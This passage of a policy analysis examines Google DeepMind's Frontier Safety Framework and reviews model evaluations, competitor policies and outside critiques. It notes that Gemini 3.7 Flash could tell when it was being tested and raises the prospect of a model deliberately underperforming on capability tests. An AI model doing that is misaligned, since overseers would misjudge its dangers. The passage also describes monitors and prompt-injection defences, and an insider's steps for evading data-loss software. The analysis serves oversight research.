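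In version 3.0, Google DeepMind removed both of these phrases and every mention of a hold. Removing the condition about other organisations strengthened the text, because Google no longer reserved a general right to wait for them, but removing the hold weakened it. Version 3.1 did not restore the hold.

| Version | If security is not ready | How Google describes the measures |
|---|---|---|
| **1.0** (May 2024) | Google "would" pause work or add protocols | A range of options, not yet matched to CCLs |
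| **2.0** (February 2025) | The response plan "may involve" a pause | Recommendations for the industry; Google's adoption may depend on others |
| **3.0** (September 2025) | No mention of a pause | Recommended levels, most effective if the whole industry adopts them |
| **3.1** (April 2026) | No mention of a pause | Same as version 3.0 |

Even careful readers can mistake the recommendations for commitments. The independent commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says in its subtitle that Google "commits to a higher security standard for misuse risks", but Google uses the verb "recommend" for Security Level 2+.

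Google still requires an internal governance body to approve the release of any model that has reached a Critical Capability Level, but it has no equally explicit rule against continuing to train a model whose weights are poorly protected.

### The acceptance test

In versions 3.0 and 3.1, Google instead has a test for whether a model's risk is acceptable "for further development or deployment". A model that has reached a CCL can pass the security part of this test in three ways:

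1. The weights have the recommended level of protection.
2. Google "otherwise" judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds what other developers give to similar models.
3. Google judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

The same three routes apply to every CCL, including full automation of AI research, for which Google recommends level 4.

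The test may be meant to serve the same purpose as the old hold. If a model fails, its risk is not acceptable for further development, so it seems Google should stop. But Google explains only the conditions for passing. It comes closest to discussing failure in its section on disclosure. If a model reaches a CCL that poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google DeepMind "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities. Officials could then respond, but Google does not say that it would stop work in the meantime.

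One of Google's two small changes to the test in version 3.1 was to shorten the phrase that introduces the conditions from "if, for example" to "if". The version 3.0 wording would have let Google accept a model on grounds it had not listed. The test is now stricter on paper, but the second route is broad enough to cover almost any reason Google might have wanted to add.

The other change made the test looser, or at least less clear. Google may now judge security adequate "based on mitigations already in place". The punctuation leaves unclear whether existing measures are enough by themselves or count only if they match those of other developers. If they are enough by themselves, Google could approve a newly dangerous model without any new security work.

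Google also reserves the right to change the recommended levels, and it has relaxed one of its reasons for doing so. Under version 2.0, it might lower a level if a model was no more capable than widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". A lack of harm from those models would be some evidence that the capability was less dangerous than Google had feared. Since version 3.0, weaker security on similar public models has been enough, even though it doesn't show how dangerous the capability is. Google could believe that a model would help terrorists and still lower the recommended level because a competitor guards a similar model badly.

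It is also unclear who makes these judgements. In version 2.0, Google named three internal councils that might approve a response plan, including its AGI Safety Council. Version 3.1 refers to governance functions without naming them, and its security test says only "we assess", without specifying whose view prevails if security and product staff disagree about whether the weights are safe enough. The independent commentary objects that Google does not say who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

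### One model, three routes

Suppose Google trains a model that reaches the cyber attack CCL, for which it recommends level 2+. Its weights have good SL2 protection, but Google has not yet set up the insider risk team or threat hunting that it lists as examples of measures at the higher level.

The first route is for Google to complete this work and conclude that the weights have reached 2+. This is the most demanding route, but Google still decides for itself what counts as 2+ because it has no fixed list of measures for the level.

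On the second route, Google finds that two competitors with similar models also have roughly SL2 protection. Because its own protection matches theirs, it may judge the weights adequately secured and continue, even though an employee could steal them as easily as before. Google could also reach the same judgment without mentioning competitors, since matching them is only an example of a reason for it.

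This route has good uses. Google might have protections that stop the same attackers as level 2+ but look nothing like the examples given for that level, and a rigid rule would force it to add measures with little benefit. Or a model of equal ability might already be free to download, so guarding Google's model would do little to keep the ability from criminals. But the same sentence also covers the case in which everyone's security is equally poor, which is a much weaker justification.

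On the third route, Google decides that publishing the weights would do more good than harm, perhaps because defenders everywhere could run the model privately to find flaws in their own software. If Google then publishes them, they no longer need protection from theft. Publication would count as an external release, so the model would have to pass the deployment part of the test. That would be difficult for a model at the cyber CCL, because anyone with the weights could try to remove its safeguards.

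Google does not say that it must publish the weights to use this route. If it judged publication beneficial but kept the model closed, the reasoning would fail, because a model that is safe enough to publish could still cause harm if stolen. Publication gives the model to attackers and defenders at the same time, whereas a secret theft gives it only to the thief.

### If every developer compares itself with the others

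The second route depends heavily on which competitors Google chooses. For example, five developers might have similar models, with one protecting its weights at SL3, three at SL2 and one at SL1.

Suppose five developers have similar models, with one developer at SL1, three at SL2 and one at SL3. If each had to match the best, four would have to improve. If each had to match the typical developer, only the one at SL1 would have to improve. If each had to match just one of the others, the four at SL2 and SL3 would already pass, and any of them could drop to SL1 and still pass. Google refers only to "other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles", which is compatible with all three rules.

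Suppose all five developers are at SL2 and use the second route. Each matches the other four, so all five pass and none has to reach 2+. They would also pass if all five were at SL1. They would still pass if all their models became much more dangerous, because each developer compares its security with its competitors' instead of with the harm a thief could do.

A developer would also need to know how well its competitors guard their weights, but companies keep many of these details secret. Google might therefore match a competitor's stated security while falling short of its actual security, or the reverse.

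The comparison is harder to use if Google is the first developer to reach a new capability, since there may be no similar model to compare with. Google would then have to reach the recommended level or give another reason for calling its security adequate.

### The collective-action argument

Google addresses the whole industry because it sees weight security as partly a shared problem. In a February 2025 blog post, Google DeepMind called it a "collective-action problem", because one developer's protection has much less social value if others leave similar models exposed. In the framework, it goes further and says its recommendations will be effective "only" if the entire field applies them.

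In a hypothetical example, five developers hold equally capable models, and each has a 20 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that all five keep their weights is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the chance of at least one theft is about 67 per cent. The table shows how that chance changes as more of the developers improve their security enough to cut their own risk to 2 per cent.

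| Developers that improve | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| One | 60% |
| Two | 51% |
| Three | 40% |
| Four | 26% |
| All five | 10% |

The first developer to strengthen its security pays the full cost and cuts its own risk by nine tenths, but lowers the total risk by only about 7 percentage points because a thief can still try four other companies. This supports Google's view that the field needs to act together.

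However, the word "only" is too strong given these numbers. If a single theft could lead to severe harm, lowering the probability of theft from 67 to 60 per cent could justify a great deal of money and delay. The first developer's improvement also makes every later one more valuable. When the other four have already improved, the last developer's improvement lowers the probability by more than 16 percentage points.

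The table also shows why waiting for others is a poor plan. If each developer waits for its competitors to improve their security, the chance of a theft stays at 67 per cent, although all of them might prefer 10 per cent. An agreement or a law could solve this by making them all improve together. Google called for common industry standards in its blog post, but it also pointed out that strong security takes time to build, so a company that starts only once everyone has agreed may not be ready for years.

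### When one developer's security matters more

The example assumes that the five models are equally good. If one developer is ahead and only its model has the dangerous capability, stealing any of the other four gives a thief nothing comparable. Until another developer catches up, cutting the leader's own risk from 20 to 2 per cent cuts the total risk by the same amount. Google's argument is therefore weakest for the leading company, which is also the first to encounter each new danger.

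The example also treats one theft as being as bad as five. That may be right if the first thief publishes the weights, since everyone then has them. But if each thief keeps its copy private, five thefts could give five separate groups the model. In the example, the expected number of thefts starts at one a year and falls by 0.18 for each developer that improves its security. By this measure, one developer's improvement is worth as much when its competitors do nothing as when they improve too.

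Other assumptions would strengthen Google's argument. If a thief could try only one company and knew which was weakest, the thief would avoid any developer that had improved, and the chance of theft would stay at 20 per cent until all five had improved. If one of the five published its weights, the security of the other four could no longer keep the capability from anyone able to run the model.

Google's security against tampering, however, has most of its value even if no competitor does the same. If someone secretly altered Gemini, the people and businesses that use it would be at risk no matter how well other companies protected their own models. Google added tampering to the framework in version 3.1 but kept its claim that the recommendations work only if everyone follows them.

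The argument is a good reason for Google to press for industry-wide rules, and in some cases a reason to accept less protection when similar models are already exposed. It doesn't show that Google should wait, and Google no longer says that it might. But the second route of the acceptance test still allows much the same result, because Google can point to its competitors' weak security as a reason to accept its own.

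### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, another AI developer, once made a stricter promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and turned RAND's SL4 into an industry-wide recommendation, but did not lower any of its existing protections.

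Anthropic's reason is close to Google's. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy therefore has separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could automate AI research, the industry column calls for security roughly in line with SL4. In its own column, Anthropic promises research projects aimed at unprecedented levels of security but does not promise to reach any particular level.

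This separation makes Anthropic's commitments easier to see. Google has one set of recommended levels and does not say which it would apply if competitors did not. But Anthropic's own plans are not always more specific about the protection itself. For weapons that already exist, it promises to maintain or improve its current safeguards, which include "a number of noteworthy security controls".

Anthropic also makes two firm commitments that depend on its competitors, both for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research:

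- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay development until it does.

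With the invented numbers, one developer's security is most valuable in these two situations, when the developer is alone in the lead and when it is the last to improve. The commitments are narrow, because Anthropic will rarely have such clear evidence about other companies. But they show that a company can accept the collective-action argument and still say when it would stop. Anthropic also says it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

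If Anthropic decides to proceed largely because other developers' models already create similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic must also compare its capabilities and protections with those of competitors in the report. Google requires neither step when it uses the second route.

In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard it was preparing for more dangerous models, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly change the risk. Google moved in the opposite direction eleven months later, adding measures against insiders to its recommendations.

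The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, one of the policies METR compares, had firmer wording when it was published in April 2025. A model with "High" capability needed security controls that met a matching standard. For "Critical" capability, OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. But it would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the competitor. Google's second route has none of these conditions. If Google had to disclose each use of the route and be more protective than its competitors, five developers could not all pass just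 by matching one another.

### Legal force

Neither Californian nor EU law requires Google to meet its recommended levels, but both add some legal pressure. California's SB 53 applies to large AI developers, including Google DeepMind, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. It does not prescribe what a company's safety framework must contain, but the company must follow the one it publishes, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The independent commentary notes that Google has no separate compliance framework, so the *Frontier Safety Framework* is probably the document it must follow. But a model that passes by the second route satisfies that framework without reaching the recommended level. The law has more force against false claims, since it bars large developers from making materially misleading statements about their compliance, according to the law firm ZwillGen.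 Even then, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law may also encourage companies to promise less, because it holds them to their own wording. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most advanced models, and Google has signed the accompanying Code of Practice, according to AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*. That duty applies whether Google calls its levels recommendations or commitments, but it is not tied to 2+ or any other level on RAND's scale.

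## What Google has reported for Gemini models

Google recommends a security level only for models at a critical capability level (CCL), so whether a recommendation applies depends on its test results. From Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 to Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, Google mostly reported that its models had crossed an alert threshold but not reached a CCL. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was an exception, because Google could not at first rule out that it had reached the CCL for CBRN weapons. Argon may be another, because according to press accounts, Google could not rule out that it had reached either the CBRN or the cyber CCL.

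| Model | Result | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| **2.5 Pro** (2025) | Cyber alert threshold reached, CCL not reached | None |
| **2.5 Deep Think** (2025) | Cyber and CBRN alert thresholds reached; CBRN CCL at first not ruled out, later judged not reached | SL2 while the doubt lasted, on a cautious reading |
| **3 Pro** (November 2025) | Cyber alert threshold reached, no CCL reached | None |
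| **3.1 Pro** (February 2026) | Cyber alert threshold reached, no CCL reached | None |
| **3.6 Flash** (July 2026) | Judged unlikely to reach any CCL; extra tests put it below the cyber CCL | None |
| **3.7 Flash** (August 2026) | CBRN and cyber alert thresholds reached, no CCL reached | None |
| **3.8 Flash** (September 2026) | Judged unlikely to reach any CCL | None |
| **4 Argon** (October 2026) | CBRN and cyber CCLs not ruled out, according to press accounts; no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research | 2+, if the press accounts are right |

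### Gemini 2.5 and the first doubtful case

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that both Gemini 2.5 models had reached the cyber alert threshold, and that Google then confirmed they were below the cyber CCL. Deep Think, a variant built for longer reasoning, had also reached the CBRN alert threshold, and Google needed further analysis to conclude that it had not reached the CBRN CCL.

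Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* gives benchmark results as of July 2025, when version 2.0 of the framework was in force. That version recommended SL2 for a model that had reached the weapons CCL, but it is unclear whether this also applied to a model that only might have reached it.

Google's general policy suggests that it did. Google DeepMind builds a safety margin into its decisions to allow for the limits of its tests and threat models. If the evidence cannot exclude a CCL, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and says it will "mitigate accordingly". Google does not say whether this policy covers the weights as well as deployment. It probably should cover both, because Google can tighten a model's refusals after a worrying result but cannot take back a stolen copy.

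Google's account of the episode does not mention a security level or any change in how it guarded the weights, so outsiders cannot tell whether the doubt affected the weights' security.

### Gemini 3 Pro: why no level applied

Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro under version 3.0 and found that it had reached no CCL. The cyber result was the closest.

Google studied at least ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the past 15 years to work out what would make a model dangerous in this domain. It split each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal. One or two experts per case estimated what each phase had cost, and Google estimated how much of the phase AI could automate. It then tested the model for skills that would make such attacks cheaper.

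Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's older test set, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. This result put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold. Each challenge covered a single step, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw, and counted as solved if at least one of 10 to 200 attempts succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 challenges in Google's newer set, which simulated attacks from start to finish.

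That is good evidence that the model could not carry out a complex attack alone, but weaker evidence about how much it could help a skilled person, who might supply the steps it gets wrong. Google called the results on the new set preliminary. It asked cybersecurity experts to review the results before it decided on the CCL.

Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than earlier models on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biological research, and beat Deep Think on one part of it. It showed no significant change on a test of virology troubleshooting. It still stayed below the CBRN alert threshold, which Deep Think had crossed, partly because Google DeepMind had updated its framework. Google DeepMind said the new version was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

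Google had other evidence for its conclusion. Experts who tried to get weapons help from the model found that it mostly saved time compared with searching the web, and that its answers often lacked detail or left out steps. Outside testers found little benefit for people without technical training. But the change shows that Google can alter the security level it recommends by moving a threshold, even if the model and the people who might steal it stay the same.

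To assess the model's AI research ability, Google used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark of research engineering problems that take people several hours. The model's total score was well below the alert threshold. Google reasoned that a model so far from automating research could not substantially speed it up either, so neither level 3 nor level 4 applied. It also noted that most of its threat models in this domain involve well-resourced actors.

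The manipulation study had 610 participants. Some talked with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and others read flashcards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures. Its effect was not significantly larger than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and the model did not come near an alert threshold.

Google then declared the model acceptable for deployment "in line with the risk acceptance criteria" of its framework. Because the model had reached no CCL, Google did not have to use any of the three routes for accepting a dangerous model's weight security. It did not state a security level with the decision. Google later extended the result to a smaller model, reasoning in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* that Gemini 3 Flash was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro and so unlikely to reach a CCL.

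### From Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* came out in February 2026. The card discloses that the model had reached the cyber alert threshold, according to *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the model card for a July release, later confirmed that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached no CCL.

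Google did not run a full assessment of Gemini 3.6 Flash. It relied on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, arguing that the new model had no material gains in the framework's domains. It also ran extra cyber tests because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the cyber alert threshold. It found that the new model was below the critical capability level (CCL).

The argument was less obvious for AI research. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 63.9 per cent on MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, against 42.6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On DeepSWE, which tests long software tasks, it scored 49 per cent against 12 per cent. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the model was better at coding but reported no extra tests of its ability to do AI research. These gains seem like a reason to run such tests, although they do not show that AI progress has sped up, which the acceleration CCL requires.

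A month later, Google made that check on a stronger model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it assessed in full under version 3.1. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model could complete individual coding tasks but could not link them into a whole research project without human help. It was below the alert threshold for both AI research CCLs. Google was therefore probably right about Gemini 3.6 Flash, though this doesn't show that skipping the test was sound.

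Gemini 3.7 Flash came closer to the weapons CCL. Some of the experts who tested it obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios they tried. But average scores were modest, and the experts had to steer the model to get certain details. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold, but it ruled out "with reasonable confidence" that the model had reached the CCL.

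Google also ruled out the lower tracked capability level (TCL) for CBRN, which is odd because one would expect a model to reach the TCL before it triggered a warning about the CCL. Google may have used different scenarios for the two, or it may have set the alert threshold early enough to fall below the TCL. The order doesn't affect the recommended security, but it makes it harder to interpret the thresholds as successive levels of danger.

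Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could correctly tell when it was in a testing environment, although it could not get around the restrictions there. If a later model recognised a test of its weapons-related abilities and deliberately did badly, Google would underestimate those abilities and might protect the model's weights too lightly.

In September, Google relied on the same results for the next model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports no material gains over Gemini 3.7 Flash in the framework's domains and concludes that the new model is unlikely to reach any TCL or CCL.

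### Gemini 4 Argon

*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 1 October that Google was releasing Argon first to a select group of trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. About two weeks later, Google opened it to paying subscribers and developers worldwide.

A staged release limits who can use a model but does little to prevent theft, because the weights exist before anyone outside Google has access. Giving some users access without guardrails could make theft more attractive if Google trained a separate version to refuse less, because a thief who took that version would not have to remove its refusals. If Google only switched off filters on its servers for these users, the weights a thief could steal would be the same.

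If the press accounts are right about the CBRN and cyber CCLs, and if Google treats a CCL it cannot rule out like one a model has reached, Argon's weights needed Security Level 2+. Argon would be the first Gemini model known to need that level, which Google had published less than six months before the defenders got access.

The alert thresholds would then have given warning, as intended, but with very different amounts of notice. Google had disclosed the cyber alert by November 2025, at least ten months before Argon's launch. It reported the CBRN alert for Gemini 3.7 Flash only one or two months before the launch. Deep Think had given an earlier CBRN warning in 2025, but under the old calibration. Two months is enough time to assign staff to hunt for intruders, but probably not to build an insider risk programme from nothing, so much would depend on what Google already had in place.

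Argon does not seem to need security level 3 or 4. Google DeepMind's main reported finding on AI research is "no significant end-to-end acceleration", which is close to a direct answer on whether the model reaches the acceleration CCL.

The words "end-to-end" matter because Google also found that AI was automating some components of the work. If AI did a fifth of a research team's work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the team would finish projects only 25 per cent faster, because the remaining four-fifths would take as long as before. As AI takes over more of the work, each further step it automates has a larger effect on the team's speed. The finding therefore describes Google's research in October 2026 and may not hold for long, even for the same model, if staff learn to use it better.

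The CBRN assessment in Google's report on Argon also includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Gemini 3.7 Flash's awareness of tests raises the same concern.

### Deployment in detail, weights in brief

Google DeepMind says on its website that its safety reports contain its full evaluation results and "mitigation plans". The plans it describes are mostly about deployment.

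| Document | Protection of the weights | Deployment safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro report** | No security level or measure given with the CCL results or the acceptance decision | Continued mitigations for CBRN and cyber; Google judged that those for cyber substantially reduced the risk |
| **Gemini 3.6 Flash card** | Not mentioned | Stronger CBRN and cyber safeguards to resist jailbreaks |
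| **Gemini 3.7 Flash card** | Not mentioned | Updated safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash card** | Not mentioned | Continuing work on resistance to jailbreaks |
| **Gemini 4 Argon report** | Not named in any heading of the chapter on mitigations | Headings on training, safeguards during use, monitoring, account enforcement, control of AI agents and trusted access |

Google had no recommended level to report on for the Gemini 3 models, because none of them had reached a CCL. Model cards are also short summaries, and the Gemini 3.7 Flash card links to a separate framework report. Some of the unspecified "mitigations" may include security measures. Flynn and colleagues wrote that Google applies both safety and security measures before models reach CCLs. But when Google writes that it "will continue to deploy mitigations", readers cannot tell whether it means better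 filters, better guarded weights or both.

That reply would not work for Argon if Google could not rule out that the model had reached two CCLs. Google's report on the model has a five-page chapter called "Safety and Security Mitigations", whose headings all concern how the model behaves, who may use it and how Google monitors it. A separate eight-page part covers how widely the misuse safeguards apply and how well they resist jailbreaks. Google may discuss the weights under another heading, but it gives deployment far more prominence than the weights in its account of mitigations.

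It has also been quite specific about deployment elsewhere. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, presented Google's safeguards when the model became widely available. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news summary of their post, describes three layers that work in real time against jailbreaks:

- Google's software analyses each request together with the conversation around it.
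- Components inside the system look for dangerous requests that seem harmless.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning and can break off a conversation that becomes dangerous.

Google also published a failure rate for a defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or piece of code. In tests, Argon followed the hidden instructions 0.7 per cent of the time. Another tool monitors an AI agent's actions and reasoning to stop it from overstepping its limits.

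A comparable disclosure about the weights might include how many people can copy them, or the result of a red team's last attempt to steal them. Google has a reason to be more guarded about the weights, since details of the systems that hold them might save a thief months of work.

This reason does not apply to the security level itself. Google has already published the level it recommends at each CCL, so a thief would learn almost nothing from a statement that Argon's weights met level 2+. Knowing that Google had judged other protections to be just as good would not help a thief much either.

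Admitting a shortfall would be riskier, because it would give thieves a reason to act before Google fixed it. But if companies report a level only when they have met it, people may start to read silence as an admission too. Google could avoid this by giving the details to an independent auditor and publishing only the fact of the audit, the systems it covered and the deadline for fixing any weaknesses.

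## Outside evidence on whether Google's protections match

People outside Google have raised three concerns about how it guards Gemini's weights: that it promises too little, that nobody can check whether it follows its own recommendations, and that its protections are too weak. Most published critiques and scores judge the promises, which critics can read in the framework. The protections are much harder to judge because no outsider has published an examination of the systems that hold the weights. The evidence on them consists of rough estimates for the whole industry, a criminal case about other Google secrets, and Google's general security record.

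Someone who knows only the framework could underestimate or overestimate Google's security. Google might protect the weights better than it has promised to, or its staff might not yet have carried out the plans it wrote down.

### Critics of the promise

In *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that version 1.0 listed several levels of security without saying which one a dangerous model would get. "We have mitigation levels, but we have no mitigation plans," he wrote. He agreed with an earlier critic, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the scorecard AI Lab Watch, that the document was weak and unambitious. Stein-Perlman had noticed that it did not contain the word "commit". Mowshowitz still thought a weak framework was far better than none, because critics could see what was missing.

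He would have accepted level 2 security on Google's scale for Gemini 1.5 Pro and its competitors, with preparations for more. He wanted level 2 or 3 for models at the lower critical capability levels (CCLs) and level 4 for those at the higher ones. He saw no real point in level 3 if other laboratories with similar models stayed at level 0. Google made a similar collective-action argument the following year.

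Google supplied the missing plans in February 2025, when it matched security levels to capabilities. But it recommended only RAND's SL2 for the misuse capabilities. By Google's own comparison, levels 2 and 3 on its old scale corresponded to roughly RAND's SL3 or SL4, so the plans offered much less protection than Mowshowitz had asked for.

The *AI Safety Index*, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute in July 2026, makes a similar complaint about commitment. Seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on evidence collected up to early June. They gave Google DeepMind a C for its safety framework, below Anthropic's B- and OpenAI's C+. The institute found that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, and it urged Google to reverse the change.

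That grade covers the whole framework, including its treatment of testing and governance. The experts did not grade weight security separately. The closest item they graded was how far companies have put safeguards in place, including controls on access to their models. Under that item, the Future of Life Institute summarises the security levels that Google recommends, but this summary is not evidence of which level Google has reached.

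### SaferAI's marks for security

In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, made a more detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. SaferAI's researchers marked twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0 per cent for not mentioning a subject, 25 per cent for covering it partly and with little detail, and 100 per cent for an exemplary treatment. Commitments worded "we will" score higher than those worded "we may". One researcher proposed each mark, and two others reviewed it for consistency.

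The table lists the marks that concern security for version 3.0 of Google's framework. The last two rows also cover matters other than the weights.

| What SaferAI looked for | Google | Highest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| A security goal for each capability threshold | 75% | 90% (G42) |
| The same goals in measurable terms | 50% | 50% (Google) |
| Precisely defined security measures | 25% | 90% (Amazon) |
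| Proof that the measures are enough | 25% | 50% (Amazon) |
| Outside verification that they are enough | 0% | 25% (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| A policy of halting work if protections fall short | 10% | 50% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI) |
| Use of external auditors | 10% | 90% (G42) |

SaferAI discloses that it helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, which holds two of the highest marks.

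Google's combined mark for its security goals was 63 per cent, the highest of the twelve companies, but its combined mark for its stated measures to meet them was 25 per cent, which put it seventh. The gap comes largely from Google's decision to adopt RAND's goals without the benchmarks.

A company can score highly for precision without having strong security. Amazon earned its 90 per cent by describing its infrastructure over nearly three pages, including the names of its encryption standards, but encryption alone would not stop an insider with access. Google has published a great deal about its security elsewhere, but SaferAI counted only the frameworks because it considers these the companies' formal commitments. SaferAI warns that a company with strong protections and a sparse document may score worse than one with weak protections and a detailed document.

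SaferAI gave Google 25 per cent for proof because Google states that its security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing. However, SaferAI found no argument for why the measures would stop the attackers in question. The score seems fair, since a test can find weaknesses without establishing that few remain.

Another of SaferAI's criticisms looks out of date. SaferAI marked Google down for making its safeguards depend on adoption by the rest of the industry, but Google had removed that condition from version 3.0.

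Version 3.1 would probably raise some marks and lower others. Google now gives more concrete examples of security measures, which should help. But three of its five recommendations are now for level 2+, which Google says addresses insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google doesn't say how reliably this level should stop them, so the mark for measurable goals might fall.

### Who could check

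Google's lowest security mark from SaferAI is for outside verification. SaferAI found that the framework doesn't mention anyone outside the company confirming that Google's security measures are sufficient.

A GovAI researcher reached a similar view of version 3.1 in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a personal assessment and not GovAI's official position. The researcher welcomes level 2+ but objects that Google promises to involve outsiders only "as needed", without saying when it would call on them, what they would do or what information they would get. The researcher contrasts this with Anthropic, which has said it will seek outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions, and suggests that Google publish similar reports.

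An outside review of a written report would help most in assessing Google's reasoning. The expert could ask why level 2+ is enough for a model that helps with weapons, or how Google decided that its protections were as good as a competitor's. But the review could leave open the main factual question of whether the protections exist. To confirm that, the expert would also need to see lists of accounts, records of access to the weights and the results of attempted break-ins.

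The Future of Life Institute also asks Google for an independent audit and an executive responsible for risk. It says it remains unclear which body inside Google could halt a deployment without senior management's agreement.

California's law gives companies some reason to follow their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But SaferAI points out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. It is especially unclear for a security level that Google only recommends. The fine is also small for a company of Google's size.

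None of this is evidence that Google falls short of its recommendations. The lack of outside checks also keeps Google from getting credit if its security exceeds level 2+.

### Estimates of the level reached

The best-informed public estimate of actual security comes from Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force. In her May 2025 talk, she estimated that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few advanced ones might have started on parts of SL4, and that some seemed to be far behind.

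She called this her own estimate and said companies do not state their levels publicly. She was well placed to make it because her task force brings together about 40 people from across the industry. But she gave no measurements and did not assign a level to any company, so her estimate applies to the industry as a whole, not to Google specifically.

"Finishing SL2" should probably not be taken too strictly, because Thiergart also said in her talk that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND's SL2 benchmark allows weights only on servers, so a laboratory that permitted this would not meet it, however good its other defences were.

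Mowshowitz had been harsher a year earlier. In *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, he wrote that the major laboratories seemed to be at level 0 of Google's scale, which he called "utterly bonkers". He gave no inside information and may have relied only on Google's name for level 0, "Status quo".

Google may have meant the label to describe ordinary industry practice or its own protection in May 2024. If it meant its own protection, it did not yet have everything in its level 1, which it put at about RAND's L3. It could still have been at SL2, so Mowshowitz's alarming description and Thiergart's milder one may refer to much the same security.

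If Google was typical in May 2025, it roughly met SL2, the level it recommended for misuse at the time. It would have needed further work to reach level 2+ and far more to reach level 4. Google may well have been better than typical, since Thiergart said most people regard it as a leader in security, though she then cited the theft by Linwei Ding as a warning. Her estimate is also a year and a half old, so Google has had time to improve.

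### What Linwei Ding took

Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on software for the data centres where Google trains and runs large AI models. Federal prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with stealing trade secrets. They described his method in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*:

1. Ding copied material from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his company laptop.
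2. He converted the notes into PDF files.
3. He uploaded the PDFs from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account.

Prosecutors said this got past Google's data loss prevention software, which is meant to stop confidential material from leaving the company. Such software often recognises files by their labels or contents, so copying the text into new files may have defeated it. The uploads ran from May 2022 to May 2023.

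There were other warning signs during that time. A Chinese start-up offered Ding the post of chief technology officer in June 2022. He went to China that October for almost five months and met investors there. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own AI company. In December 2023, while he was in China again, a colleague scanned his access badge at a Google building, which made it look as if he was at work.

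Google found out about Ding's other career through an event that anyone could have heard about. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024) reports that the company learned in the last days of 2023 that Ding had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Security staff then reviewed surveillance footage and saw a colleague using Ding's badge on three days that December.

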